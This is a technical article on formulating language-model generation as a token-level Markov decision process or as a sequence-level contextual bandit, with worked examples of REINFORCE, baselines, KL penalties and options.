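# Token-Level and Sequence-Level Formulations of Language Generation as a Decision Process

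## Language models, policies and the two choices of action

A language model is a program that reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into them by fixed rules. A typical model chooses from between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens at each step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). To answer a prompt, the model draws one token from its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a special end-of-sequence token. The generated text is its response.

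People usually judge a response as a whole rather than token by token, so training a model on their judgments requires choosing what counts as one action. The token-level formulation treats each token as an action, which makes generation a Markov decision process. In the sequence-level formulation, the whole response is one action and generation is a contextual bandit. The terms "Markov decision process" and "contextual bandit" come from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn behavior from rewards.

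### From token probabilities to the probability of a text

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole response as a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and the prompt together with those tokens is the prefix. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9, then a full stop 0.8, then the end-of-sequence token 0.95. The probability of that response is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The product is exact and does not assume that tokens are independent, because each factor depends on everything before it. The same network therefore defines a distribution over next tokens and, by multiplication, a distribution over whole responses.

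*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) puts the number of possible twenty-token sentences at roughly $10^{94}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000. That is too many to list, but with the chain rule, drawing one or computing the probability of any given one takes only twenty steps.

Models first learn these probabilities from human text, by maximum likelihood: the training program adjusts the network's parameters so that the texts people actually wrote become as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

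$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

So raising the probability of a whole human text is the same objective as raising the probability of each of its tokens, given the human tokens before it. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, write the objective for a translation model both ways, one line under the other. At this stage nobody needs to choose a unit of action. (They also point out a weakness, exposure bias: the model practices on human prefixes but must later continue its own.)

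### Two kinds of decision problem

A Markov decision process describes a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The transition is the physical process by which the room warms or cools to its next state. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of a target of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "below 70, always on".

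The aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over time. A discount, a number between 0 and 1, often shrinks later rewards. With a discount of 0.9, three comfortable readings in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 3.

The value of a state is the return expected if the policy continues from there, so a room at 67°F normally has a higher value than a room at 50°F. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same state. Suppose a thermostat still flips its switch at random in a room at 50°F. Neither action earns an immediate reward, since the room is too cold either way, but turning the heater on has a positive advantage because it leads to better states. A learner with good value estimates can therefore tell useful actions from useless ones long before the reward arrives.

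One can also learn a policy without a reward, by recording what a competent person does with the heater at each temperature and training a program to predict the recorded action from the state. This is called behavioral cloning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classes it as learning from demonstrations and notes that the supply of near-optimal demonstrations limits how well the learned policy can perform. If we assume that writers act one token at a time, maximum-likelihood training on human text has the same form, with the writer as the expert, the prefix as the state and the next token as the recorded action.

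A contextual bandit is simpler. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) introduces the idea with the everyday example of online advertising. A visitor opens a web page (the context), the site displays one advertisement (the action), and the visitor clicks or does not (the reward). The choice of advertisement does not affect which visitor arrives next. The click data don't show whether a different advertisement would have been clicked, so the site has to divide its attempts between the best one known so far and ones about which little is known. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines has the same problem.

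In a bandit, the policy has no later state to influence, so discounting has no effect and the value of a context is the reward the policy can expect there. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, states that a full reinforcement-learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit if actions have no effect on the next state. The bandit is thus a special case of the Markov decision process, which is why a single training run can fit both descriptions, depending on what counts as one action.

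### Training on preferences, and a mismatch inside it

The boundary starts to matter once developers train on human judgments instead of human text. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT became the template for it, and Lambert gives the dataset sizes used for that model. First, supervised fine-tuning continues maximum-likelihood training on about 10,000 examples of good answers to prompts. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model is a network that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model on 31,000 prompts to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy, usually the supervised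 fine-tuned model.

The reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response over the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored response a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the response the person chose and $y_r$ the one the person rejected. The raters judged only complete responses, and the formula includes no scores for partial ones.

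The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The full objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. A response that has become four times as likely as it was under the reference policy enters that average as $\log 4$, about 1.39. One reason for the penalty, which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives, is that a reward model is only trustworthy near the kind of text it saw in training. Another, from Cai, is that without it the model would pile its probability onto a few high-scoring responses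 and lose variety. By the chain rule the log-ratio is again a sum over tokens, so a programmer can charge the penalty token by token.

Except for that last convenience, the objective concerns whole responses. Yet the usual optimizer, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), comes from problems with many steps, such as games and robot control. As usually applied to language, PPO treats each token as an action and each prefix as a state. It trains an additional network to estimate the value of every prefix, and assigns the reward model's score only at the end-of-sequence token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call this an "interesting contradiction" because developers learn the reward as if for a bandit problem and then optimize it token by token.

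The word "contradiction" seems too strong, because a reward that comes late is compatible with many actions. A chess game, for example, has many moves but is won or lost only at the end. Text generation differs from chess in that no opponent replies between actions, and the next state is just the old prefix plus the token the model has drawn. Cai concludes that a full response is better viewed as one action, since prompts come independently from a fixed dataset and the response to one has no influence on the next. But the independence of prompts doesn't settle whether splitting a response into steps helps a learner find out which part of it was good.

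Kaufmann and colleagues see advantages in each view. Under the bandit view, the learner does not need to explore how the environment reacts, because appending a token has a predictable result, and so simpler training methods can be used. The other view helps when a reward is a sum over steps, as is common in robotics. A reward model can then learn to credit the steps that recur in preferred examples, which a single score for the whole does not directly allow.

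Practitioners combine elements of both formulations. In comparing RLHF with ordinary reinforcement learning, Lambert lists the completion as the action and says there are typically no state transitions, while a later chapter of the same book presents PPO as the main example of the token-level view. Even developers who take that view almost always set the discount to 1, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) does in its definition. Lambert's reason is that the score applies to the response as a whole, so weighting tokens by their position would be arbitrary.

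### Where the two views came from

Both kinds of problem go back to the 1950s. Sokolov and colleagues trace learning from bandit feedback to a 1952 paper by Robbins. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces Markov decision processes to Bellman's work on optimal control.

The bandit view reached text generation through machine translation, because rating a machine's translation costs much less than commissioning a professional one. Sokolov and colleagues tested whether a system could learn from ratings alone. They took a system built on European Parliament proceedings and had it re-rank its own candidate translations of news commentary. They simulated user ratings with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a reference translation, and hid the reference from the learner. Learning from one score per translation raised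 BLEU on the test set from 0.258 to 0.271, a little under half of the way to the 0.285 reached by a system trained on news commentary itself. They also explicitly distinguished their bandit formulation from earlier work that modeled language tasks as a sequence of states with an action and a reward at each.

Kreutzer and colleagues applied the method to neural networks. Their system samples a full translation word by word, receives a single score for it and adjusts its parameters. This improved translations by 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks, again with simulated ratings. They describe the earlier bandit approach as reinforcement learning on "one-state Markov decision processes", which is the sequence-level formulation. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) documents a public competition on the topic held that same year.

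The token view did not simply replace an earlier bandit view. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) already treated generation as a series of actions with a reward only at the end, and in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a second network, the critic, to predict the value of each output token. Nguyen and colleagues then combined the two views. Their translator receives one rating per sentence, as in a bandit, but their algorithm treats each word as an action and subtracts an estimate of the prefix's value from the rating. They had first tried the critic of Bahdanau and colleagues but could not get reasonable results. In the earlier work, the critic had access to reference translations and a reward at every step, neither of which was available in their setting.

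The mixture that Rafailov and colleagues found curious in 2024 was therefore at least seven years old by then. The PPO pipelines took the same form. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) fitted a reward model to people's choices among four continuations, added a KL penalty and optimized the result with PPO. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) dates the method's use at scale to InstructGPT. The terms are still not quite settled. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) contrasts a "completion-level" view with a "token-level" one, while *SeeUPO* (2026) uses "sequence-level" for the former.

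Does it matter whether the action is a whole response or a single token, given that the response and its tokens are the same text with the same probability? The answer depends on where the two formulations provably agree, and on whether an intermediate unit, such as a sentence or a call to an outside tool, would work better than either. Another question is what units people plan in when they write, and whether a model trained on their finished text has learned anything that deserves to be called their policy. The practical questions include whether an imitator's errors accumulate as a text gets longer, which tokens should get credit for a good score, and how training should correct for samples that an outdated version of the model generated. They also include what direct preference methods such as DPO, which skip the separate reward model, assume about the unit of action.

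## The two formulations defined, and what they share

Both formulations have the same training objective and, in the simplest case, the same parameter update. Most disputes about them concern additions to that case, so it helps to write out the simple case in full first.

### The token MDP and the response bandit

In the token-level formulation, or token MDP, the state at step $t$ is the prefix, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, and the first state is the prompt alone. The action is the next token $y_t$. The transition deterministically appends that token to the prefix, so $s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t})$. The reward is 0 for every token except the end-of-sequence token, whose reward is the score $R(x, y)$ of the finished response. The process then enters an absorbing state, where it stays with zero reward. Prompts come from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the discount factor is 1. *Baselines and Score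 Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* adds the assumption that every response ends eventually, which developers enforce with a maximum length.

In the sequence-level formulation, or response bandit, the policy receives a prompt $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$ and picks a complete response $y$, and the episode ends with reward $R(x, y)$. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines the two formulations side by side and omits the transition from the sequence-level one because nothing follows the action.

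The difference shows up in what can have a value. In the token MDP every prefix has one:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x, y) \mid x, y_{<t}\big]$$

In the response bandit, only the prompt has a value. *SPPO* (2026), a training method for long reasoning tasks that adopts the bandit view, calls this value the problem's "solvability". For a task with right and wrong answers, it is the model's success rate on that prompt.

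Appending a token to a prefix has only one possible result, and it gives no reward until the text is complete. The value of choosing a token before then is therefore the value of the longer prefix it creates. The value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each token.

This decision process is unusual because all the randomness comes from the policy and none from the environment, and because each state contains the complete list of actions that led to it. A prefix can therefore be reached in only one way. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls this property history-injectivity and contrasts it with a robot arm, which can reach the same position by many different motions. The prefixes form a tree with the prompt as its root. Every prefix branches once for each token in the vocabulary, and no two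 branches rejoin.

Siboni also points out that the states form a tree even when transitions are random. When a model calls a search engine, the next state can't be predicted, but its context includes the search results, so each state still has only one history.

### An example with two tokens

In a small example, the vocabulary has two tokens, "a" and "b", and every response is exactly two tokens long, so no end-of-sequence token is needed. At each step, the policy picks each token with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for "aa" and 0 for "ab", "ba" and "bb".

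In the response bandit formulation, this is a choice among four actions, each with probability 0.25. One of them earns a reward of 1, so the expected reward is 0.25.

In the token MDP, the policy chooses a token at three prefixes: the empty prefix, "a" and "b". After "a", the second token completes "aa" half of the time, so the value is 0.5. After "b", the reward is impossible, so the value is 0. The value at the start is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is again 0.25.

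The agreement holds in general. Each response corresponds to one path through the tree, the probability of the path is the product of its token probabilities, and the rewards along it add up to $R(x, y)$ because all but the last are 0. Hence

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, y_t)\Big]$$

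The two formulations also have the same best response, "aa". In the bandit, it has the highest reward of the four responses. In the token MDP, we find it by working backwards from the second token. After "a", the better token is "a", so the prefix "a" is worth 1 under the best policy. The prefix "b" is still worth 0, so the best first token is "a".

The two formulations can also express the same policies. Any distribution over responses can be broken into next-token probabilities, each of which is the probability of the prefix that includes the token divided by the probability of the prefix before it. For example, a policy that writes "aa" half of the time and "bb" the other half can work token by token, picking "a" or "b" with equal probability and then repeating it.

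Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) go further in *Back to Basics*. They argue that because the transitions are deterministic, the problem reduces to a bandit with the prompt as its only real state, and that modeling partial responses is unnecessary when only full ones earn a reward. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) call the token MDP "degenerate", on the view that writing tokens one by one merely assembles the arm of the bandit and does not navigate an environment. They base this on the assumptions that states are just sequences of past actions and that the training algorithm splits the final reward evenly across all tokens.

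The reduction is correct about the objective, but it seems to imply too much about learning. A maze with fixed walls is also deterministic, and treating a complete list of turns as a single action would not change which list is best. Most people would still expect someone learning the maze to benefit from knowing which corridors are dead ends. The prefix "b" is a dead end because its value of 0 means that the second token no longer matters, and the response bandit cannot represent this. The even split of the reward is a choice about the algorithm, so a developer can drop it without changing the states, actions or rewards.

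### REINFORCE in both formulations

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient $\nabla J$, which raises $J$ fastest. Computing the gradient exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from samples. The basic method is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992.

For the response bandit the derivation takes one line. For a given prompt,

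$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The middle step uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can sample a response, score it, and change the parameters to make that response more probable in proportion to its score. The vector $\nabla \log \pi$ is called the score function, though it is unrelated to the reward.

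For the token MDP, start from the same expression, but write the reward as a sum over steps and the score function as a sum over tokens. This yields a product for every pair of a reward at step $k$ and a token at step $t$. When the reward came before the token, the product averages to zero. Given the prefix, the earlier reward is a fixed number, and the score function of the next token has mean zero:

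$$\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s_t) = \nabla \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

In other words, a token gets no credit for rewards that were already in hand. What remains is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r(s_k, y_k)$$

where $G_t$ is the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from step $t$ onward. If the only reward comes at the end, then it lies ahead of every token, and $G_t = R(x, y)$ at every position. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, identify this as the core of several popular algorithms. The common factor then moves outside the sum:

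$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the bandit update. The two sides are equal for every sampled response, not just on average. So a program that multiplies each token's log-probability by the same final reward is running the bandit algorithm, even if its documentation describes tokens as actions.

### Baselines, and the first difference

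REINFORCE is noisy. If all responses to a prompt score between 7 and 8, for example, each update makes the sampled response more likely by a large amount, and only small differences between these large updates distinguish better responses from worse ones. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, by the zero-mean identity above, provided that $b$ doesn't depend on the action whose log-probability gradient it multiplies.

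A baseline for the response bandit may depend on the prompt, for instance as an estimate of the prompt's value, and on other responses to that prompt. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples a group of responses and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. Suppose one response out of four succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The baseline is 0 for the successful response and 1/3 for each failure, so the weights are 1 and −1/3. Subtracting the average of the whole group instead gives 0.75 and −0.25. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* shows that this gives the RLOO gradient times a constant, $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, even though each response's own reward enters its baseline, which seems to break the rule. The constant amounts to a slightly lower learning rate.

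All of these baselines use one number per response, so the token and bandit updates stay identical. The token MDP also allows a baseline that depends on the prefix and therefore differs from token to token. He et al. prove that such a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It does change individual updates, in a way that subtracting a single number from the response's reward could not reproduce.

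The two-token example shows the difference. Each of the three prefixes has one adjustable parameter, $u$ at the start, $v$ after "a" and $w$ after "b". The policy chooses "a" at these prefixes with probability $\sigma(u)$, $\sigma(v)$ and $\sigma(w)$ respectively, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A uniform policy has all three parameters at 0. The score function is then 0.5 for the parameter at a prefix where the policy chose "a", −0.5 where it chose "b", and 0 at a prefix it never visited. Each cell below gives the resulting update to $(u, v, w)$.

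| Sampled response | No baseline | Baseline 0.25 for the whole response | Baseline equal to the prefix's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.375, 0.375, 0) | (0.375, 0.25, 0) |
| ab | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.125, 0.125, 0) | (−0.125, 0.25, 0) |
| ba | (0, 0, 0) | (0.125, 0, −0.125) | (0.125, 0, 0) |
| bb | (0, 0, 0) | (0.125, 0, 0.125) | (0.125, 0, 0) |
| Average | (0.125, 0.125, 0) | (0.125, 0.125, 0) | (0.125, 0.125, 0) |
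| Total variance | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.047 |

The averages match, as they must. The whole-response baseline cuts the variance by a third, and the prefix baseline cuts it by half. Much of the additional reduction comes from the last parameter, $w$. After "b", the next token doesn't affect the reward, but the whole-response baseline still pushes $w$ down after "ba" and up after "bb", and these pushes cancel only over many samples. The prefix baseline after "b" is the prefix's value, 0, so it never moves $w$.

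These values are exact, though, and a real program has to learn them. Ahmadian and colleagues ran an approximate test, training 7-billion-parameter models both with REINFORCE, using a moving average of past rewards as the baseline, and with "vanilla policy gradient", which learns a baseline for each prefix. GPT-4 then compared the outputs with reference texts. REINFORCE, the whole-response version, won 70.7% of comparisons on a summarization dataset, against 70.4% for the prefix version. On a dialogue dataset it won 37.9% against 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% against 52.3% with another. Small gaps are unsurprising, since the two methods have nearly the same expected gradient. The results suggest that the learned prefix baseline wasn't worth adding in these experiments, but they don't show that accurate prefix values would be useless. The two versions also differ in how they apply the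 KL penalty, because the prefix version assigns each token only the part of the penalty that comes after it.

### The KL penalty by token and by response

The penalty for drifting from the reference policy has the same double form as the reward. Since its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, one can take each term and average it first over the next token given the prefix, which yields a KL divergence between two next-token distributions, and then over the prefixes the policy produces:

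$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives the derivation line by line for texts of a fixed length. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) supplies the additional step needed for texts of varying length. Once a text has ended, both models stay in the absorbing state with probability 1, so the remaining terms are 0. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) writes the penalized objective in both formulations in a single equation.

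As a numerical check, suppose the reference is still the uniform policy and the trained policy starts with "a" with probability 0.8, follows "a" with another "a" with probability 0.9, and remains uniform after "b". The divergence between the next-token distributions is 0.193 at the start, 0.368 after "a" and 0 after "b". The trained policy reaches the prefix "a" 80% of the time, so the expected sum is 0.193 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.487. At the sequence level, the four responses have probabilities of 0.72, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.1 under the trained policy and 0.25 each under the reference, and the average log-ratio under the trained policy is also 0.487.

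Equal quantities can still differ in how easy they are to estimate. If a program samples "ab" and uses the response's log-ratio as its estimate, it gets −1.14, although a KL divergence cannot be negative. Adding up the exact next-token divergences along the sampled path gives 0.56 for a response that starts with "a" and 0.19 for one that starts with "b". Both are much closer to the true divergence of 0.487. Amini and colleagues prove that this token-wise estimator is unbiased and never has a higher variance than the log-ratio estimator, and they report much more stable estimates for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews.

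Despite this equality, adding up the gradients of the token penalties along a sampled text does not give the gradient of the whole penalty, as Tang and Munos (2025) warn in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The sum ignores the effect of an early token on which prefixes come later. In the example, raising the probability of "a" at the start makes the policy arrive more often at the prefix where it differs from the reference. The full derivative with respect to $u$ is 0.281, but the token-by-token sum gives only 0.222, about a fifth too little. Tang and Munos found loss functions with this error in widely used open-source training code. They also found programs that differentiate the sampled log-ratio, which produces no penalty on average because the gradient of the log-ratio is the score function, whose mean is zero. One of their corrections is to weight each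 token's score function by the log-ratios from that token onward, which is REINFORCE with the penalty as a reward at every step.

### What breaks the equivalence

Some departures from the simple case, such as a prefix-dependent baseline, change the individual updates but not the objective. Intermediate rewards can do the same. Suppose a developer gives 0.5 for a first "a", then adds 0.5 if the next token is "a" and subtracts 0.5 if it is "b". The totals are still 1 for "aa" and 0 for everything else, so the objective is unchanged, but the reward-to-go at the second token is now 0.5 or −0.5 instead of 1 or 0. He and colleagues prove a related general result. If a response's score equals the sum of its true token rewards, scores for whole responses are enough for an unbiased gradient, even when nobody knows the token rewards. If the intermediate rewards add up to something else, such as a bonus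 for every "a", the token MDP has a different objective from the original bandit.

A discount factor below 1 changes the objective whenever responses differ in length. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 10-token answer is worth 0.91 at the start. At the end of a 100-token answer it is worth 0.37, and after 1,000 tokens about 0.00004. In the token MDP, a short answer therefore has a higher return than a long one with the same final reward, while in a bandit with the original reward the two are equal. Applying the same discount to the bandit's reward would make the objectives match again, but few developers would choose such a reward deliberately.

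Dividing by length has a similar effect and is easier to overlook. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares each response with others in its group, averages over the tokens of a response instead of summing over them. Liu and colleagues show that the losses of GRPO and a related method, REINFORCE++, both contain the factor $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In on-policy training, where samples come from the current policy, this is the same as running REINFORCE with the reward divided by the length. Subtracting a baseline can then change the expected gradient. With a baseline of 0.5, a wrong answer of 10 tokens gets a weight of −0.05, while a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.005, so the model can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth of responses during this kind of training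 to the even spread of credit together with the division by length. They dispute the claim in the report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that longer responses reflect the emergence of better reasoning.

The two formulations agree on truncated responses only if both apply the same rule for rewarding them. If the reward depends on an end-of-sequence token, a response that hits the maximum length receives no reward in the token MDP, whereas a grader in the bandit formulation might give it partial credit. A program that trains a value network could also replace the missing reward with the estimated value of the last prefix, which would be 0.5 for the example cut off after "a". The KL identity also depends on how each formulation treats truncation, and *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) states it for the case in which both sides use the same distribution over terminating sequences.

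The gradient equality assumes that the samples come from the policy being trained. When they come from an older version, the program has to reweight them with importance ratios, and using one ratio per token gives a different gradient estimate from using one ratio for the whole response. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the token version only approximates the gradient of the true objective, and that the approximation is good only while the two policies are close.

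### What the tree costs

If the expected gradients are the same, the main advantage of the token MDP is that it gives a value for each prefix, but those values are hard to learn because the prefixes form a tree. In an ordinary decision process, different trajectories can reach the same state. Suppose one robot reaches a doorway quickly and then gets lost, while another wanders to the same doorway and then goes straight to the goal. A learner can combine the first robot's path to the doorway with the second robot's path from it to get a route that neither robot took. Once two token sequences differ, they never reach the same prefix again, so a learner can't combine them in this way.

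If we extend the example to responses of 20 tokens and let the reward depend only on how many of them are "a", a learner needs to know only its position and the count so far, which makes 210 situations. But the tree has 1,048,575 prefixes at which the policy must choose, and a learner that keeps a separate entry for each must learn about "ab" and "ba" separately, even though the same rewards are reachable from both. With real tokenizers, the same word can often be one token or two, so even identical text can appear at different places in the tree.

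A value network computes its estimate from the content of the prefix instead of keeping a separate entry for each one, so what it learns from "The capital of France is" can carry over to "France's capital city is". Different branches share what is learned only through this generalization, which is approximate and not guaranteed, and how well it works has to be tested empirically. Zheng and colleagues exclude value networks from their analysis because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to build reliable ones in a general and scalable way.

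## Sentences, turns and tool calls as actions

An action can also be something between a single token and a whole response, such as a phrase, a line of a proof, a reply in a conversation or a call to a search engine. Choosing among these requires some idea of what makes something an action. Three criteria seem natural, though they often pick out different units: the agent could have done otherwise, the environment responds to it, and someone evaluates it.

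### Testing the criteria

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Mississippi" into "Mississ" and "ippi". After the first half, the model might give the second half a probability of 0.999. In the token MDP, "ippi" counts as an action because the vocabulary contains thousands of alternatives, but the model was almost certain to produce it. Nobody responds to or scores half a word, and adding "ippi" barely changes the value of the prefix. Such a token also contributes little to the REINFORCE update, since the gradient of a log-probability is close to zero when the probability is close to 1. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, note that a ChatGPT token averages three quarters of a word, so a response contains about a third more tokens than words. They describe merging tokens into longer units as "reversing tokenization", and they propose units longer than a word, since "Big Apple" means New York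 only as a pair.

The tree of prefixes also treats two tokenizations of the same word as different choices. Suppose a model produces a word as one token with probability 0.6, or as two tokens with a combined probability of 0.02. The user sees the same word either way, so nobody can respond to the difference or prefer one version. By the second and third criteria, there is only one action, with probability 0.62. The response bandit has the same problem if we identify a response with its token sequence. The expected reward is unaffected, but the log-probability that a training program computes for the sampled tokens differs slightly from that of the text the user reads.

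A chat reply meets all three criteria when a real user can respond to it. In standard RLHF it meets only two, because the episode ends with the reply and no user responds.

When a model calls a search tool, it chooses what to search for and the search engine responds, but usually nobody scores the search itself. The search results enter the context alongside the model's own tokens, but they are not an action because the model did not choose them.

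Each criterion is therefore useful for a different question. Training can change behavior only where the agent could have acted differently. The agent gets new information when the environment responds, and reward when someone evaluates what it did. Much of the disagreement over whether to treat tokens or responses as actions seems to come from prioritizing one criterion without saying so.

### Two nested problems

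Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, emphasize the environment's response. They describe fine-tuning a chat model as two nested problems. In the outer problem, a person writes a prompt, the model replies, and the person writes again. The person is the environment, and each whole reply is a single action.

The inner problem is how to choose that reply. There are far too many possible replies to compare, so developers make the model pick one token at a time. Knox and colleagues call this an artificial constraint that makes the choice tractable, but they take no position on whether developers should treat the inner problem as token-level reinforcement learning. In InstructGPT's training, PPO works on the inner problem, and the reply's score comes from the outer problem.

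One could reply that the model does commit to each token, because an ordinary language model can't delete a token once the program has sampled and appended it. A model that opens with "The answer is 42, because" has to continue from there, even if working through the problem first would have led it to 41. It can add a correction, but the user will still see the mistake. So the inner problem has real states, and early tokens limit what can follow.

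This is true, but it doesn't make the token an action in the outer problem. Suppose a program samples eight complete replies and sends the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. The model also committed to every token in the other seven, but the user never sees them. Developers can change how the program produces a reply without changing what the user can do. "Artificial" is therefore a fair description of the constraint's origin, but the constraint still has consequences. The outer boundary can also move. If a user can interrupt a voice assistant mid-reply, the environment responds to something shorter than a full reply.

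### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) develops a general theory of actions that take several steps, called options. An option has an initiation set (the states in which it can start), a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In one example, opening a door, the option can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it terminates when the door is open.

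An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step. A fixed sequence of actions is also an option, but in general an option's policy can react to what happens along the way. Choosing among options turns the original problem into a semi-Markov decision process, in which decisions can last different numbers of steps. Each option still consists of single steps, so an agent can interrupt it when a better one becomes available. Sutton and colleagues show that doing so can improve on the original plan.

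For text, the simplest option is to keep sampling from the language model until some condition holds, and the condition determines the formulation:

- Stopping after every token gives the token MDP.
- Stopping at punctuation or a line break gives a sentence-level or segment-level formulation.
- Stopping when the model hands over to a user or a tool gives a turn-level formulation.
- Stopping only at the end-of-sequence token gives the response bandit.

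The model samples token by token whether an action is a sentence, a turn or a tool call, so it can write the same texts with the same probabilities. The definition of an action affects where the training program estimates values and how much text each importance ratio covers.

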